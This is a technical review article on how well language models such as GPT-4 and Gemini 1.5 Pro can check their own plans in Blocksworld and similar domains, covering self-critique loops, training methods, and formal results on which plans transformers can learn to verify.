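The formula also uses the same chance of success for every attempt, although some tasks are much harder than others. If GPT-4 never finds a valid plan for a task, each new round only adds another chance of accepting an invalid one. A checker that accepts 20% of invalid plans has a 96% chance of accepting at least one out of 15, if its errors are independent. This helps explain why the 84% false positive rate that Valmeekam and colleagues reported in 2023 seems to contradict the table above. GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans, but the count included only the final plan for each task, and a loop that stops at the first approval will mostly end with approved plans. The table's lower rate describes the checker's verdict on a typical plan, but users have to rely on the system's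 final plans, which the 84% rate describes.

In graph colouring, the limit of 15 rounds matters too. GPT-4 should accept about 6% of colourings, so it would accept none in 38% of tasks, and the last attempt would then count. If the later colourings had been as good as the first, the loop should still have solved about 13% of tasks, but it solved 2%. The later attempts were probably worse, since each followed a longer list of failed colourings and mostly false criticisms. Stechly and colleagues also found that performance fell as the number of rounds grew.

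### Asking for step-by-step checks

Stechly and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 checked better when it wrote out its reasoning first. In the Game of 24, this raised the checker's accuracy from 87% to 98.8%, and the self-critique loop solved 32% of tasks instead of 3%. Using the sound checker was only slightly better, at 38%. Writing out the reasoning required 17 times as much output text.

In Blocksworld, the false positive rate fell from 18.55% to 7.6%, but the false negative rate rose from 15.48% to 23.9%, and the loop solved 53% of tasks instead of 55%. In graph colouring, the false negative rate fell from 96% to 60%, yet the loop solved none of the 100 tasks. At those rates, GPT-4 should have produced and accepted about six correct colourings in the first round alone. Presumably it judged its own colourings less accurately than those in the test set, but the published figures aren't enough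 to confirm this.

The Game of 24 result is therefore an important exception to the pessimistic reading. Checking a Game of 24 answer takes only a few steps of arithmetic, whereas checking a Blocksworld plan requires tracking many facts over the whole plan. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a later model, did much better on planning tasks when it checked each action in turn.

### Does the criticism help at all?

A loop with a sound checker gives the model both an explanation of what went wrong and another attempt. To separate the effects of the two, Stechly and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4 the original prompt, without feedback or any record of earlier failures, and used the sound checker to pick out any valid answer.

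| Domain | Told only "wrong" | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |
| Graph colouring | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Game of 24 | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |

With 25 fresh attempts per task and no criticism, GPT-4 solved 72% of the Blocksworld tasks. In the other three domains, fresh attempts did better than every kind of feedback. They can also use fewer tokens, because each round of the feedback loop repeats the whole growing history.

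The extra attempts help only if there is a reliable way to choose among them. When the researchers took the most common of 15 answers instead of using a sound checker, the scores were 42%, 4%, 14% and 6%, about the same as for a single answer. In Blocksworld, 15 attempts raised the score by 2 percentage points with a vote and 28 with VAL.

From this, Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism matters much less than earlier work claimed, and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. Their data support this in three domains, but not in Blocksworld. There, GPT-4 solved 87% of tasks within 15 rounds when it was told the first error in each plan, compared with 68% for 15 fresh attempts and 60% when it was told only that the plan was wrong. With 100 tasks, these differences are too large to attribute to chance. An earlier run by Valmeekam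 and colleagues found a smaller difference, with 74% for a bare "wrong" and 86% for the first error, but it covered only 50 tasks. Accurate criticism apparently helps when the model understands the domain well enough to use it.

The low quality of GPT-4's criticism of its own plans matters more because GPT-4 could have used accurate feedback. In 28 of the 100 Blocksworld tasks, 25 fresh attempts produced no valid plan, but many of these tasks became solvable once VAL reported the first error. As a critic, GPT-4 almost never supplied that information.

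Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes and rates partial solutions during a search, had solved 74% of the same Game of 24 tasks. For about the same money, Stechly and colleagues solved 70% by asking GPT-4 for 150 complete answers and filtering them with a sound checker. Huang and colleagues compared debates between several copies of a model with simple voting. On school mathematics, a debate that used nine responses scored 83.0%, while a vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

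### Retrieval or reasoning?

The Arizona group attributes these failures to approximate retrieval, which is also why they doubted that checking is easier than planning for a language model. Kambhampati (2024) argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that a model builds a likely continuation of the prompt word by word from patterns in its training text, whereas a database retrieves an exact record. The model generates its verdict on a plan the same way, whether or not that verdict resembles anything in the training text.

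The best evidence that GPT-4 does not simply apply the rules as written comes from changing the names in Blocksworld. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld tasks when the prompt contained no worked example. It solved one with misleading names and none with random strings of letters and digits, which have no misleading meanings to confuse it. Changing the names in PDDL prompts also reduced the number solved, from 106 to 3, so the English wording was not to blame. Checking got worse too. False negatives rose from 15% in Blocksworld to 97% in Mystery Blocksworld, the renamed version, although a program that applied the rules as written would give the same verdict in both.

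These results show that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar names, but not that it was only retrieving. A system capable of limited reasoning could still lose track when every term is strange, as people might too. In the human baseline for Blocksworld, 39 of 50 participants wrote a valid plan, but they worked with ordinary blocks, so there is no human score for the renamed version. When GPT-4 wrote out the state before each action, it solved 54 of 600 tasks with misleading names and one worked example, compared with 26 without this step. The score is still poor, but the improvement is hard to explain if only the names mattered.

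The simplest version of the theory has difficulty explaining the step-by-step results in the Game of 24. GPT-4 had probably not seen most of those thousands of expressions together with verdicts, yet it judged almost 99% of them correctly once it worked through the arithmetic. A defender of the theory could reply that GPT-4 retrieved each small step, such as 4 × 6 = 24, and combined them. But VAL also checks a plan by following familiar rules one step at a time, as a careful person would. If this counts as retrieval, a model that relies on retrieval need not be a bad checker.

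The theory is also hard to refute as it stands. Kambhampati argues that even if further training on planning problems made a model much better at them, this would only turn planning into retrieval from memory. On that view, no benchmark result could count against the theory. A more direct test would compare GPT-4's accuracy on each task with how closely the task resembles its training text, but OpenAI has not published that text. Researchers could also look for a representation of the blocks' positions inside the model, which these experiments did not attempt.

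The group proposed a design called LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests plans and external checkers accept or reject them. The error rates measured for GPT-4 are enough to justify using this design with it, whether or not the group's theory explains them.

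## Gemini 1.5 Pro checking each action in turn

The case against self-critique rested largely on one model, GPT-4, and on prompts that mostly let it decide how to check a plan. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave models much stricter instructions in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. The paper was published in December 2025 but used models from October 2024, chiefly Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, self-critique raised Gemini's score from 49.8% to 85.5% without an outside checker.

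### The critique prompt

The loop is similar to the one GPT-4 ran, with a limit of ten retries. VAL scores the final plan, but Gemini doesn't receive the score.

The critique prompt contains the PDDL domain file, the task and the plan. For each action, it tells the model to do three things:

1. Find the action's preconditions in the domain file.
2. Check whether they are met.
3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

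The model must not skip any action and must end with one of three fixed phrases: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached. These instructions amount to VAL's replay procedure, written out in prose.

Bohnet and colleagues also tried adding eight worked checks to the prompt and taking a majority vote among five separate critiques of the same plan. To make the worked checks, they wrote one by hand, had the model produce others on training tasks, and kept only those whose verdicts agreed with a PDDL validator. Gemini had no outside help during the test, but a validator helped choose the examples it learned from.

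### How close it came to a perfect checker

For comparison, the researchers ran the same loop with VAL supplying the feedback. The table's last column shows the gain from self-critique divided by the gain from VAL, calculated from their scores.

| Tasks | Single answer | Self-critique | VAL as checker | Share of VAL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
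| The same, with five votes | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages, and in Mini-Grid a robot uses keys to get through rooms. GPT-4's self-critique had achieved about a third of VAL's gain in Blocksworld. Gemini achieved a larger share than that on everything except the hard Mini-Grid tasks. Its share was lower on the harder version of each domain, and it also fell when the Blocksworld tasks grew from five blocks to seven. These drops would be expected if the checker has some chance of error at each step, although the row for 3–7 blocks also lacks the eight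 worked checks that the first row had.

In Mystery Blocksworld, the main obstacle was now writing valid plans rather than checking them. With five votes, Gemini solved 37.8% of the tasks, indistinguishable from the 37.3% it solved with VAL. More than 60% of the tasks remained unsolved because Gemini could not write a valid plan in eleven attempts, even with VAL's explanation of each failure. GPT-4, by contrast, had rejected nearly every valid plan once the names changed.

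The method also worked with other models. With a critique prompt that had no worked checks, GPT-4o rose from 42.8% to 64.2% on the tasks with 3–5 blocks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. The much smaller Gemma 2 27B improved modestly in Logistics and not at all in Blocksworld.

Some of the largest gains came from a collection of nine further domains with only 21 tasks each. In one about satellites, Gemini's score rose from 4.7% to 91.4%, and in one called Movie, from 3.8% to 100%. These figures probably overstate the benefit of self-critique. Earlier researchers had solved all the Movie tasks without any critique by asking a model to reason step by step. Gemini's planning prompt told it to output only the plan, so it couldn't write out any states until the critique. Part of the gain may therefore come from letting the model reason at all. GPT-4 did somewhat better in Mystery Blocksworld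 when it wrote out the state after each action, so a planner that did the same here might have needed less correction.

### Which instructions mattered

Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the prompt one after another to find out what made it work, using 1,000 Blocksworld tasks with 3–7 blocks. In every version, 55–57% of the first plans were valid, so the differences in the final score come from the critique.

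| Critique prompt | Final score | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight worked checks, five votes | 84.6% | 14,000 |
| Eight worked checks, two votes | 84.5% | 12,200 |
| Eight worked checks | 79.7% | 6,300 |
| No worked checks | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Also without the domain file | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also without the three-step instruction | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Also without "verify each action" | 57.5% | 3,400 |

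The removals are cumulative, so the drop from 79.5% to 64.0% reflects the loss of the domain file and the three-step instruction. The instruction alone accounts for about ten points of the drop. The last version still asked Gemini to evaluate the plan carefully and to reason in a chain of thought, but it gained almost nothing over a single answer. To improve, Gemini had to go through the actions one at a time, and it did much better when the prompt also explained what to do with each one. The eight worked checks made practically no difference.

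Removing the domain file, which contains the rules, lowered the score by surprisingly little, only five points, presumably because Gemini had learned the rules of Blocksworld in training. This helps in a benchmark but is a weakness in an audit, where the checker should apply the specification it is given. If someone changed a precondition in the file, a model that relied on its training could approve plans that the new rules forbid.

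With the weakest prompt, Gemini approved bad plans early and stopped before it ran out of attempts, as the number of calls shows. Without voting, each round takes two calls, one for the plan and one for the critique, so the weakest prompt used about 1.7 rounds per task and the prompt without worked checks used about three.

### Why false positives accumulate

Bohnet and colleagues tracked the checker's errors over the rounds and found that false positives built up, while false negatives were very rare. This is partly because the loop stops once the checker accepts a plan, so an invalid plan that it accepts is never corrected. If it rejects a valid plan, the model tries again, and the next valid plan will probably pass.

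Suppose a model has 1,000 tasks, half its plans are valid in every round, and its checker accepts 98% of valid plans and 10% of invalid ones. In the first round, it accepts 490 valid plans and 50 invalid ones. The other 460 tasks go to a second round, including 10 whose valid plans were wrongly rejected. The checker accepts about 23 more invalid plans in the second round and about 11 more in the third, and the total number of accepted invalid plans levels off at about 93. The number of valid plans rejected in each round falls from 10 to 5 to 2, and most of those tasks soon end with an accepted valid plan.

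This is worse on real tasks because the easy ones leave the loop first, and further rounds on the hard ones mostly produce more invalid plans, as with GPT-4.

This also helps explain the voting results. With two votes, a tie counted as a rejection, so both critiques had to approve the plan. That rule makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common, which is useful when a false negative only leads to another round. Two votes raised the score from 79.7% to 84.5%, and five votes added almost nothing more. At least some of Gemini's errors must have differed between critiques, because a second vote would not have helped if they had all been identical.

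Even the best version leaves a substantial error rate. With five votes on tasks with 3–5 blocks, 10.7% of the final plans were invalid, and with one critique on tasks with 3–7 blocks, 20.5% were. These rates may be tolerable where a bad plan does little harm, but a reader of the final output can't tell which plans are invalid.

### One critique in detail

A full exchange in the study's appendix gives some idea of the quality of the written checks. Blocks 5, 2, 1 and 4 form a tower, with 5 at the top, and block 3 stands beside it. The goal is to have 3 on 2, 2 on 5 and 1 on 4. Gemini's first plan fails at the ninth action, which picks up block 2 while block 3 is on top of it. Gemini identified this action and gave the correct reason, but it also gave a false one, that block 2 was not on the table. It then found the first impossible action in each of the next two plans. GPT-4 had never found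 the first impossible action in its own plans, although a single exchange is weak evidence.

Gemini's final approval is correct, but it doesn't follow from the written record. After the sixth action, Gemini's written state lists block 3 as both clear and not clear, and it omits the fact that block 2 is on block 5. Gemini's conclusion nonetheless lists that fact as true.

The check also doesn't match the plan printed above the approval, which is the first plan again, with twelve actions. The check covers eight actions, which differ from the printed plan from the fourth onwards. Only the eight-action plan is valid. The researchers may have pasted the wrong plan into the appendix, or Gemini may have changed the plan while copying it out and so approved a different plan from the one it was given. VAL reads the plan from a file, so it can't make this kind of error. When a language model does the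 checking, it would help to have a program compare the actions in its critique with those in the plan.

### Is this a contradiction of the GPT-4 results?

The two studies used Blocksworld tasks from the same benchmark but differed in almost everything else. Stechly and colleagues described the tasks to GPT-4 in English and included one example plan. Bohnet and colleagues described them to Gemini in PDDL, with 16 example plans and a different critique prompt. Bohnet's group tested some of these differences separately by running Gemini with one example plan and the critique prompts written for GPT-4. One of those prompts called for a verdict in a fixed format, and the other called for reasoning before the verdict.

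| Notation | Critique prompt | Single answer | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Verdict only | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| English | Reasoning first | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| PDDL | Verdict only | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| PDDL | Reasoning first | 39.2% | 65.0% |

Under the conditions closest to the original ones, Gemini gained less than one point, whereas GPT-4 had gained 15 despite starting with better plans. The new results are therefore hard to attribute simply to a stronger model. Notation and reasoning both made a large difference to Gemini, and each increased the effect of the other. Asking for reasoning first added 10 points to its final score in English and 18 in PDDL. PDDL may make checking easier because each precondition has exactly the same form in the rules and in the state, so the model can compare the two directly.

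The researchers also changed the number of example plans, the critique instructions and the worked checks between the last row of this table and the main result of 85.5%, so the effect of each change is unclear from these two results. The ablations suggest that the instructions mattered a great deal and the worked checks very little, but those tests used larger tasks and 16 example plans throughout.

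The effect of the choice of model is the biggest unknown, because neither study tested the original GPT-4 with the three-step prompt. Asking for reasoning first had not helped GPT-4 in Blocksworld, whereas it helped Gemini in both notations. PDDL might not have helped GPT-4 either, because the model had solved fewer Blocksworld tasks from PDDL prompts than from English ones in earlier tests. GPT-4o did benefit from the three-step prompt, but it is a different model.

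The ablations also do not show how much the content of Gemini's criticism mattered. Fresh attempts without any criticism, filtered by the same self-check, might have done nearly as well. GPT-4's fresh attempts did so in three of four domains when a sound checker filtered them.

These results contradict the broad claim that language models cannot usefully criticise their own plans. The narrower finding about GPT-4 still holds, since Gemini failed in much the same way when given similar instructions.

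### Training a model to track states

Prompting a model to write out each state doesn't ensure that the states are right. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) trained models to write them more accurately. Their method, PDDL-INSTRUCT, first trains the model on valid and deliberately invalid plans, each with an explanation of why its actions work or fail. In a second training phase, the model writes plans as sequences of state, action and next state, and VAL checks every step.

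The second phase penalises the model for each fact it gets wrong. If s is the state the model wrote and s′ the true one, the distance between them is |s \ s′| + |s′ \ s|, the number of facts that appear in one list but not the other. In the bad plan for the three blocks, a model that stacked A on B but failed to delete "B clear" would be off by one fact, which is enough to make the next action look possible. A further step trains the model on whole plans and VAL's verdict on each.

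At test time, the model writes a single chain and VAL only scores it. Verma and colleagues used 100 tasks per domain, and these are the scores for Llama-3-8B, a small open model:

| Domain | Before training | First phase only | Second phase only | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28% | 78% | 72% | 94% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 1% | 32% | 17% | 64% |
| Logistics | 11% | 23% | 45% | 79% |

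Both phases' scores come from training with VAL's detailed error reports. When VAL reported only whether each action was valid, the score in Mystery Blocksworld was 49% instead of 64%. Verma and colleagues report similar gains for GPT-4, which reached 91%, 59% and 78%. There is more reason for caution about the GPT-4 figures, because the method adjusts a model's weights with custom loss functions and OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights.

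These tests measure how often the model writes a valid plan, not how well it judges one. Training included a term for predicting whether a plan was valid, so the model presumably learned something about judging plans. But Verma and colleagues list accurate self-critique as future work, and the published scores aren't enough to calculate a false positive rate.

One of their sample training prompts shows why explanations need checking too. It starts with three blocks on the table and a plan that fails because it stacks A without picking it up first. The explanation gives a "correct sequence": pick up A, stack it on B, pick up B, stack it on C. This is the earlier bad plan for three blocks without its first two actions, and it fails for the same reason. VAL would have rejected it at the third action, because B can't be picked up while A is on top of it.

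Verma and colleagues conclude that PDDL-INSTRUCT improves planning in general, because scores rose in all three domains. A stronger test would use domains the model had not trained on. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, ran such a test on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on plans from ten domains. It wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new tasks in those domains and for none of the 500 tasks in two unfamiliar ones. They also tried using VAL's verdicts as a reward, with full marks for a valid plan and a small penalty for an unmet precondition. The model learned in fewer passes through the data but still scored zero in the unfamiliar domains. This model was much smaller than Llama-3-8B and wrote only actions, without states, so PDDL-INSTRUCT might transfer better, but high scores in familiar domains are not evidence that it does.

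### Training a model to give verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models to judge their own solutions, though to mathematics problems rather than plans. They trained two copies of each of three sizes of Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. They rewarded one copy for solving problems. The other copy also solved problems, but they rewarded it only for correctly judging whether its solutions matched the known answers. Half the solutions in each training batch were correct, so the model could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

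The first two columns of results below are average scores on six sets of mathematics problems. The other three show how accurately each model judged solutions by a different model.

| Model size | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge | Judging: before training | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
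| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to solve problems does not make it better at checking, while training it to check makes it about as good at solving as direct training does. The first claim holds for the two smaller models. But at 7 billion parameters, training to solve improved the model's verdicts by 4.4 points, nearly as much as training to check did. The asymmetry may therefore shrink as models grow, but they did not test any larger models.

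More surprisingly, the models trained to judge wrote much shorter solutions, in the largest case about a quarter of the length. Chen and colleagues think this is because these models notice errors sooner and write fewer checks that change nothing. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best averages for the smallest and largest models, at 22.7% and 40.3%.

This might not carry over to planning, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is an open question. A model often has to work through a mathematics problem to judge an answer to it, so rewarding good verdicts also rewards good solving. But judging a plan only requires replaying its actions, so a model could become excellent at it without getting any better at finding plans, just as VAL can check plans but not make them.

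All three training methods get the right answers from outside the model, either from VAL or from an answer key. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested training without such a source, using logic puzzles in which some people always lie and the others always tell the truth. Gemma 3 4B solved 31.0% of the puzzles before training. Training on its own verdicts raised this to 44.8% at best, compared with 53.3% when the verdicts came from the known solutions. The 12-billion-parameter version nearly closed the gap, reaching 52.8% with its own verdicts and 53.6% with the known solutions, but only through a resource-intensive procedure in which it criticised and revised its answers over several turns.

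## Which plans a transformer can learn to check

VAL checks a plan of 200 actions the same way it checks a plan of six, by repeating one step. A model that learned to check plans from examples may not have learned such a procedure, and it will eventually be given a plan longer than any in its training data. Researchers call success on such inputs length generalisation. Sarrof and colleagues studied which planning domains allow this in transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Their models read an initial state, a plan and a goal, then answer "correct" or "incorrect" without writing out any states.

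### Programs that can only count

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, its attention mechanism computes weighted averages over the tokens so far. Equal weights give the share of tokens with some property, so counting is fairly easy. Picking out one distant token, such as the latest action that moved block B, is harder because that token's weight must stay large relative to all the others, however long the text becomes.

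C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, is a small programming language built around this strength. At each position in a text, a C-RASP program can test which token is there, count the positions so far that meet some condition, and add, subtract or compare counts. A version called C-RASP[Pos] can also look a fixed number of tokens back. To check whether a text contains "ab", for example, a C-RASP[Pos] program counts each b that comes right after an a and accepts if the count is at least one.

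Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, connected these programs to learning. They imagined a learner that sees the right answer for every text up to length n/2 and chooses the simplest transformer that gets all of those texts right. Simplicity is measured partly by having few layers and little attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP[Pos] program solves the task, then for every n above some threshold, the chosen transformer is also right on all texts up to length n. The proof works because the candidates can follow only finitely many algorithms, and longer texts eventually rule out each wrong one.

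The theorem doesn't specify how large n must be, and ordinary training doesn't search for the simplest transformer. The theorem also leaves open whether a transformer might succeed on texts of double length without such a program. The experiments are therefore important. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on texts of up to 50 tokens from 17 simple formal languages, then tested them on texts of 101 to 150 tokens. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which the team had found programs and failed on the four for which it had proved that none exist.

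### Four kinds of planning domain

Sarrof and colleagues sort planning domains by what their actions can do to the facts.

| Class | What defines it | Example | Does a counting program exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | Actions never make a fact false | A robot that changes rooms but still counts as being in the old one | Always |
| Well-formed | Every listed effect changes the state | Blocksworld | Always |
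| General STRIPS | An effect may already hold | Adding red to a bag that may already contain it | Not for some domains |
| Conditional effects | What an action does depends on the state | A switch that turns a lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on | Not for some domains |

Delete-free domains are unrealistic, but planners use them for estimates, as in the FF heuristic. The four-action version of Blocksworld is well-formed. Stacking A on B, for instance, requires B to be clear and makes "B clear" false. It also requires the hand to be holding A, so "hand empty" is false before the action and true after it.

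In a well-formed domain, no two actions can make the same fact true without another making it false in between. A program can therefore work out whether a fact holds from a formula:

(1 if the fact was true at the start, otherwise 0) + times made true − times made false.

The result is 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the bad plan for the three blocks, "hand empty" is true at the start, and the first four actions make it true twice and false twice. The formula gives 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the hand is empty at step 5. "B clear" is also true at the start, but stacking A on B makes it false, which gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The plan therefore fails at step 5, which is to pick up B.

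The full program does this for every precondition of every action. It then counts the actions with an unmet precondition and the unmet goals, and accepts the plan if both counts are zero. The formula can give wrong results after an invalid action, but that action is already enough for the program to reject the plan. In a delete-free domain the test is simpler, since a fact holds if it was true at the start or an earlier action made it true.

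### Coloured balls and the last action that mattered

In a domain called Colors, actions add a colour to a bag or remove it. The well-formed version allows an addition only if the colour is absent and a removal only if it is present. The general STRIPS version allows both at any time, and a redundant action changes nothing. Consider two sequences in the general version, both starting with an empty bag:

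| Actions | Additions − removals | Is red in the bag? |
|---|---|---|
| add red, remove red, add red | 2 − 1 = 1 | Yes |
| add red, add red, remove red | 2 − 1 = 1 | No |

The totals are the same, so a checker cannot use them to determine whether the bag contains red. The well-formed version avoids this problem by forbidding the second action of the second sequence. In the general version, the checker has to find the last action that added or removed red, and any number of actions on other colours may have followed it.

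This is the same problem as recognising a formal language called FlipFlop. Its texts use three letters: b turns a switch on, a turns it off, and e leaves it alone. A text belongs to the language if the switch ends up on. Sarrof and colleagues translated FlipFlop directly into a STRIPS task with one fact, three actions and no preconditions. Huang and colleagues had proved that no C-RASP[Pos] program recognises FlipFlop, so none can check every plan for this task.

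*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) shows that even a small transformer can represent FlipFlop in principle, but that standard transformers fail to extrapolate. One reason is dilution, in which attention spreads over more tokens as the text grows. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports a similar pattern across other tasks that transformers can express in principle, where success on longer inputs varies in line with C-RASP[Pos].

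A recent result might let researchers test individual planning tasks before training a model. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether a regular language (one that a machine with finitely many states can recognise) has a program in basic C-RASP. The valid plans for a single STRIPS task form a regular language. However, the algorithm's running time depends on the size of an algebraic description of the language, which can be enormous for a task with many facts.

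### Lights Out and parity

Conditional effects create a different obstacle. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours from on to off or from off to on, and the goal is to turn everything off. A light's final state depends on whether it was switched an odd or even number of times. C-RASP programs can compare two counts, but they cannot tell whether an arbitrarily large count is odd. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP[Pos] program recognises parity, the language of texts with an even number of a's.

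Sarrof and colleagues showed that checking Lights Out plans is at least as hard. Take three lights in a row, all off. Pressing the left light and then the middle one changes only the right light, because the two presses cancel out on the others. Pressing the left light twice changes nothing. Now take any text of a's and b's, and replace each a with "left, middle" and each b with "left, left". The resulting plan leaves all the lights off exactly when the text has an even number of a's. A C-RASP[Pos] program that could check such plans would therefore also solve parity, which is impossible. (Each letter becomes two presses because the proof requires replacements of equal length.)

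The same puzzle also has a well-formed version, with a separate action for each combination of states that the affected lights could be in before a press. Pressing a corner light affects that light and its two neighbours, so it needs 2³ = 8 actions, and the whole five-by-five board needs 512. Each action specifies which of the affected lights were on beforehand, so whoever writes the plan has to keep track of the lights, and the checker only has to confirm that this record is consistent.

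### More objects than in training

With a fixed set of objects, a C-RASP[Pos] program can have a separate line for every possible action, such as "stack A on B". This fails when longer plans also involve new objects, so Sarrof and colleagues extended the language to C\*-RASP, which can also test whether object names at two places in the text match. For example, if a robot picks up ball 7 in room 2, the program looks for an earlier fact that put the same ball in the same room, without needing a separate line for ball 7.

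A similar learning theorem holds for C\*-RASP, and the four classes of domains divide as before. C\*-RASP programs exist for all delete-free domains and all well-formed domains, whether or not the number of objects grows. Each of the other two classes contains domains with no such program, but the negative results do not apply to every domain in those classes.

### Training on 100 actions, testing on 200

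Sarrof and colleagues trained models from scratch, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model. The training plans had 11 to 100 actions, and the test plans had up to 200. Half the plans were valid, so guessing would score 50%. Besides Colors and Lights Out, they used Heavy Grippers, in which a robot carries balls between rooms and needs a charged battery to lift the heavy ones.

The following scores come from tests with a fixed number of objects, 15 in Colors and 140 in Heavy Grippers. The length ranges are approximate.

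| Domain and version | 140–160 actions | 160–180 actions | 180–200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors, well-formed | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Colors, general STRIPS | 67.1% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Heavy Grippers, well-formed | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Heavy Grippers, delete-free | 100% | 98.3% | 90.1% |

Both Colors models were almost perfect at the plan lengths used in training, so a test on short plans would not have shown the difference between them. Adding objects also widened the gap. On plans of 100 actions, the general STRIPS model fell from 80.2% with 13 objects to 66.6% with 15, while the well-formed model stayed above 99%.

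Even the good scores do not show that these models are sound checkers, because the published accuracies do not separate accepting invalid plans from rejecting valid ones. With equal numbers of valid and invalid plans, accuracy is (t + 1 − f)/2, where t and f are the shares of valid and invalid plans that the model accepts. A model with 99.3% accuracy could therefore have a false positive rate of up to 1.4%, and one with 90.1% accuracy could have a rate of almost 20%.

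The Lights Out results appear to fit the theory best, but the high score on the well-formed version is weak evidence that the model tracked the lights. The model for the version with conditional effects scored no better than chance, even at the lengths it had trained on, while the model for the well-formed version was nearly perfect at every length. However, each invalid test plan was a valid plan with its last action replaced. In a valid plan, the last press must turn off every light it affects, so all of them must be on beforehand. On this board, the replacement press always affects at least one light that is already off. Since each action in the well-formed version specifies the states of the affected lights before the press, a model could get every answer right by reading only the last action. The theorem doesn't depend on this experiment.

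Heavy Grippers has a milder limitation because it was the only domain whose test set included plans with an impossible action, and that action always came last. The experiments contained no errors like the one in the bad blocks plan, which goes wrong at the fifth of its six actions. The Colors comparison is more convincing because both versions contained the same type of error and the altered action could be anywhere in the plan.

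### Attention that favours the latest action

Changing the attention mechanism can remove the FlipFlop obstacle. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, used stick-breaking attention, which favours recent tokens. If S(i, j) is a score between 0 and 1 for how relevant action j is to action i, the weight on j is

S(i, j) × (1 − S(i, j+1)) × … × (1 − S(i, i−1)).

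A relevant action in between has a score near 1, which brings the weight on j close to zero. Almost all the weight therefore falls on the latest relevant action, which determines whether a precondition holds.

They trained models on sequences of up to 50 actions and tested them on sequences of up to 200, plus some setup steps in both cases. A model's answer for a sequence counted as correct only if it judged every action correctly.

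| Domain | Stick-breaking | Standard attention, sinusoidal positions | Standard attention, rotary positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 99.8% | 23.7% | 36.3% |
| Ferry | 99.9% | 25.8% | 53.0% |

Sinusoidal and rotary encodings are two ways to represent each token's position in a transformer. About a quarter of the test sequences were no longer than those in training, so the sinusoidal scores are roughly what a model would get if it failed on every longer sequence.

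These failures count against an optimistic reading of the theory, because Blocksworld and Ferry are both well-formed and counting should have been enough. They do not contradict the theorems, which cover transformers with learned position encodings or none. But many current language models, including Llama, use rotary encodings, and Sarrof and colleagues leave extending their guarantees to these for future work.

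The standard models had nonetheless learned the rules. Núñez-Molina and colleagues queried each model for the facts that held before and after every action, and reconstructed the preconditions and effects from its outputs. An ordinary planner using rules extracted from short sequences solved all the test problems in both domains. The models apparently failed only at applying those rules over long sequences, and a program such as VAL could do that instead.

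### How far benchmark results carry over

Sarrof and colleagues manually examined the ten domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition and judged seven of them well-formed. Whether a domain is well-formed sometimes depends on the starting states. In Ferry, boarding a car makes "car on ferry" true, but the action does not require the car to be off the ferry. The domain is well-formed only because the program that generates the tasks never puts a car on the ferry and at a dock at the same time. A hand-written task file could break that assumption.

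Satellite is not well-formed, because a satellite can take the same picture twice. This repetition doesn't interfere with counting, since no action deletes the fact that the picture exists. Repetition causes problems when actions can also undo the repeated effect. Many everyday instructions work this way, such as locking a door that may already be locked or setting a variable to a value it may already have. A model that checks long plans reliably on competition domains may therefore do much worse on ordinary tasks.

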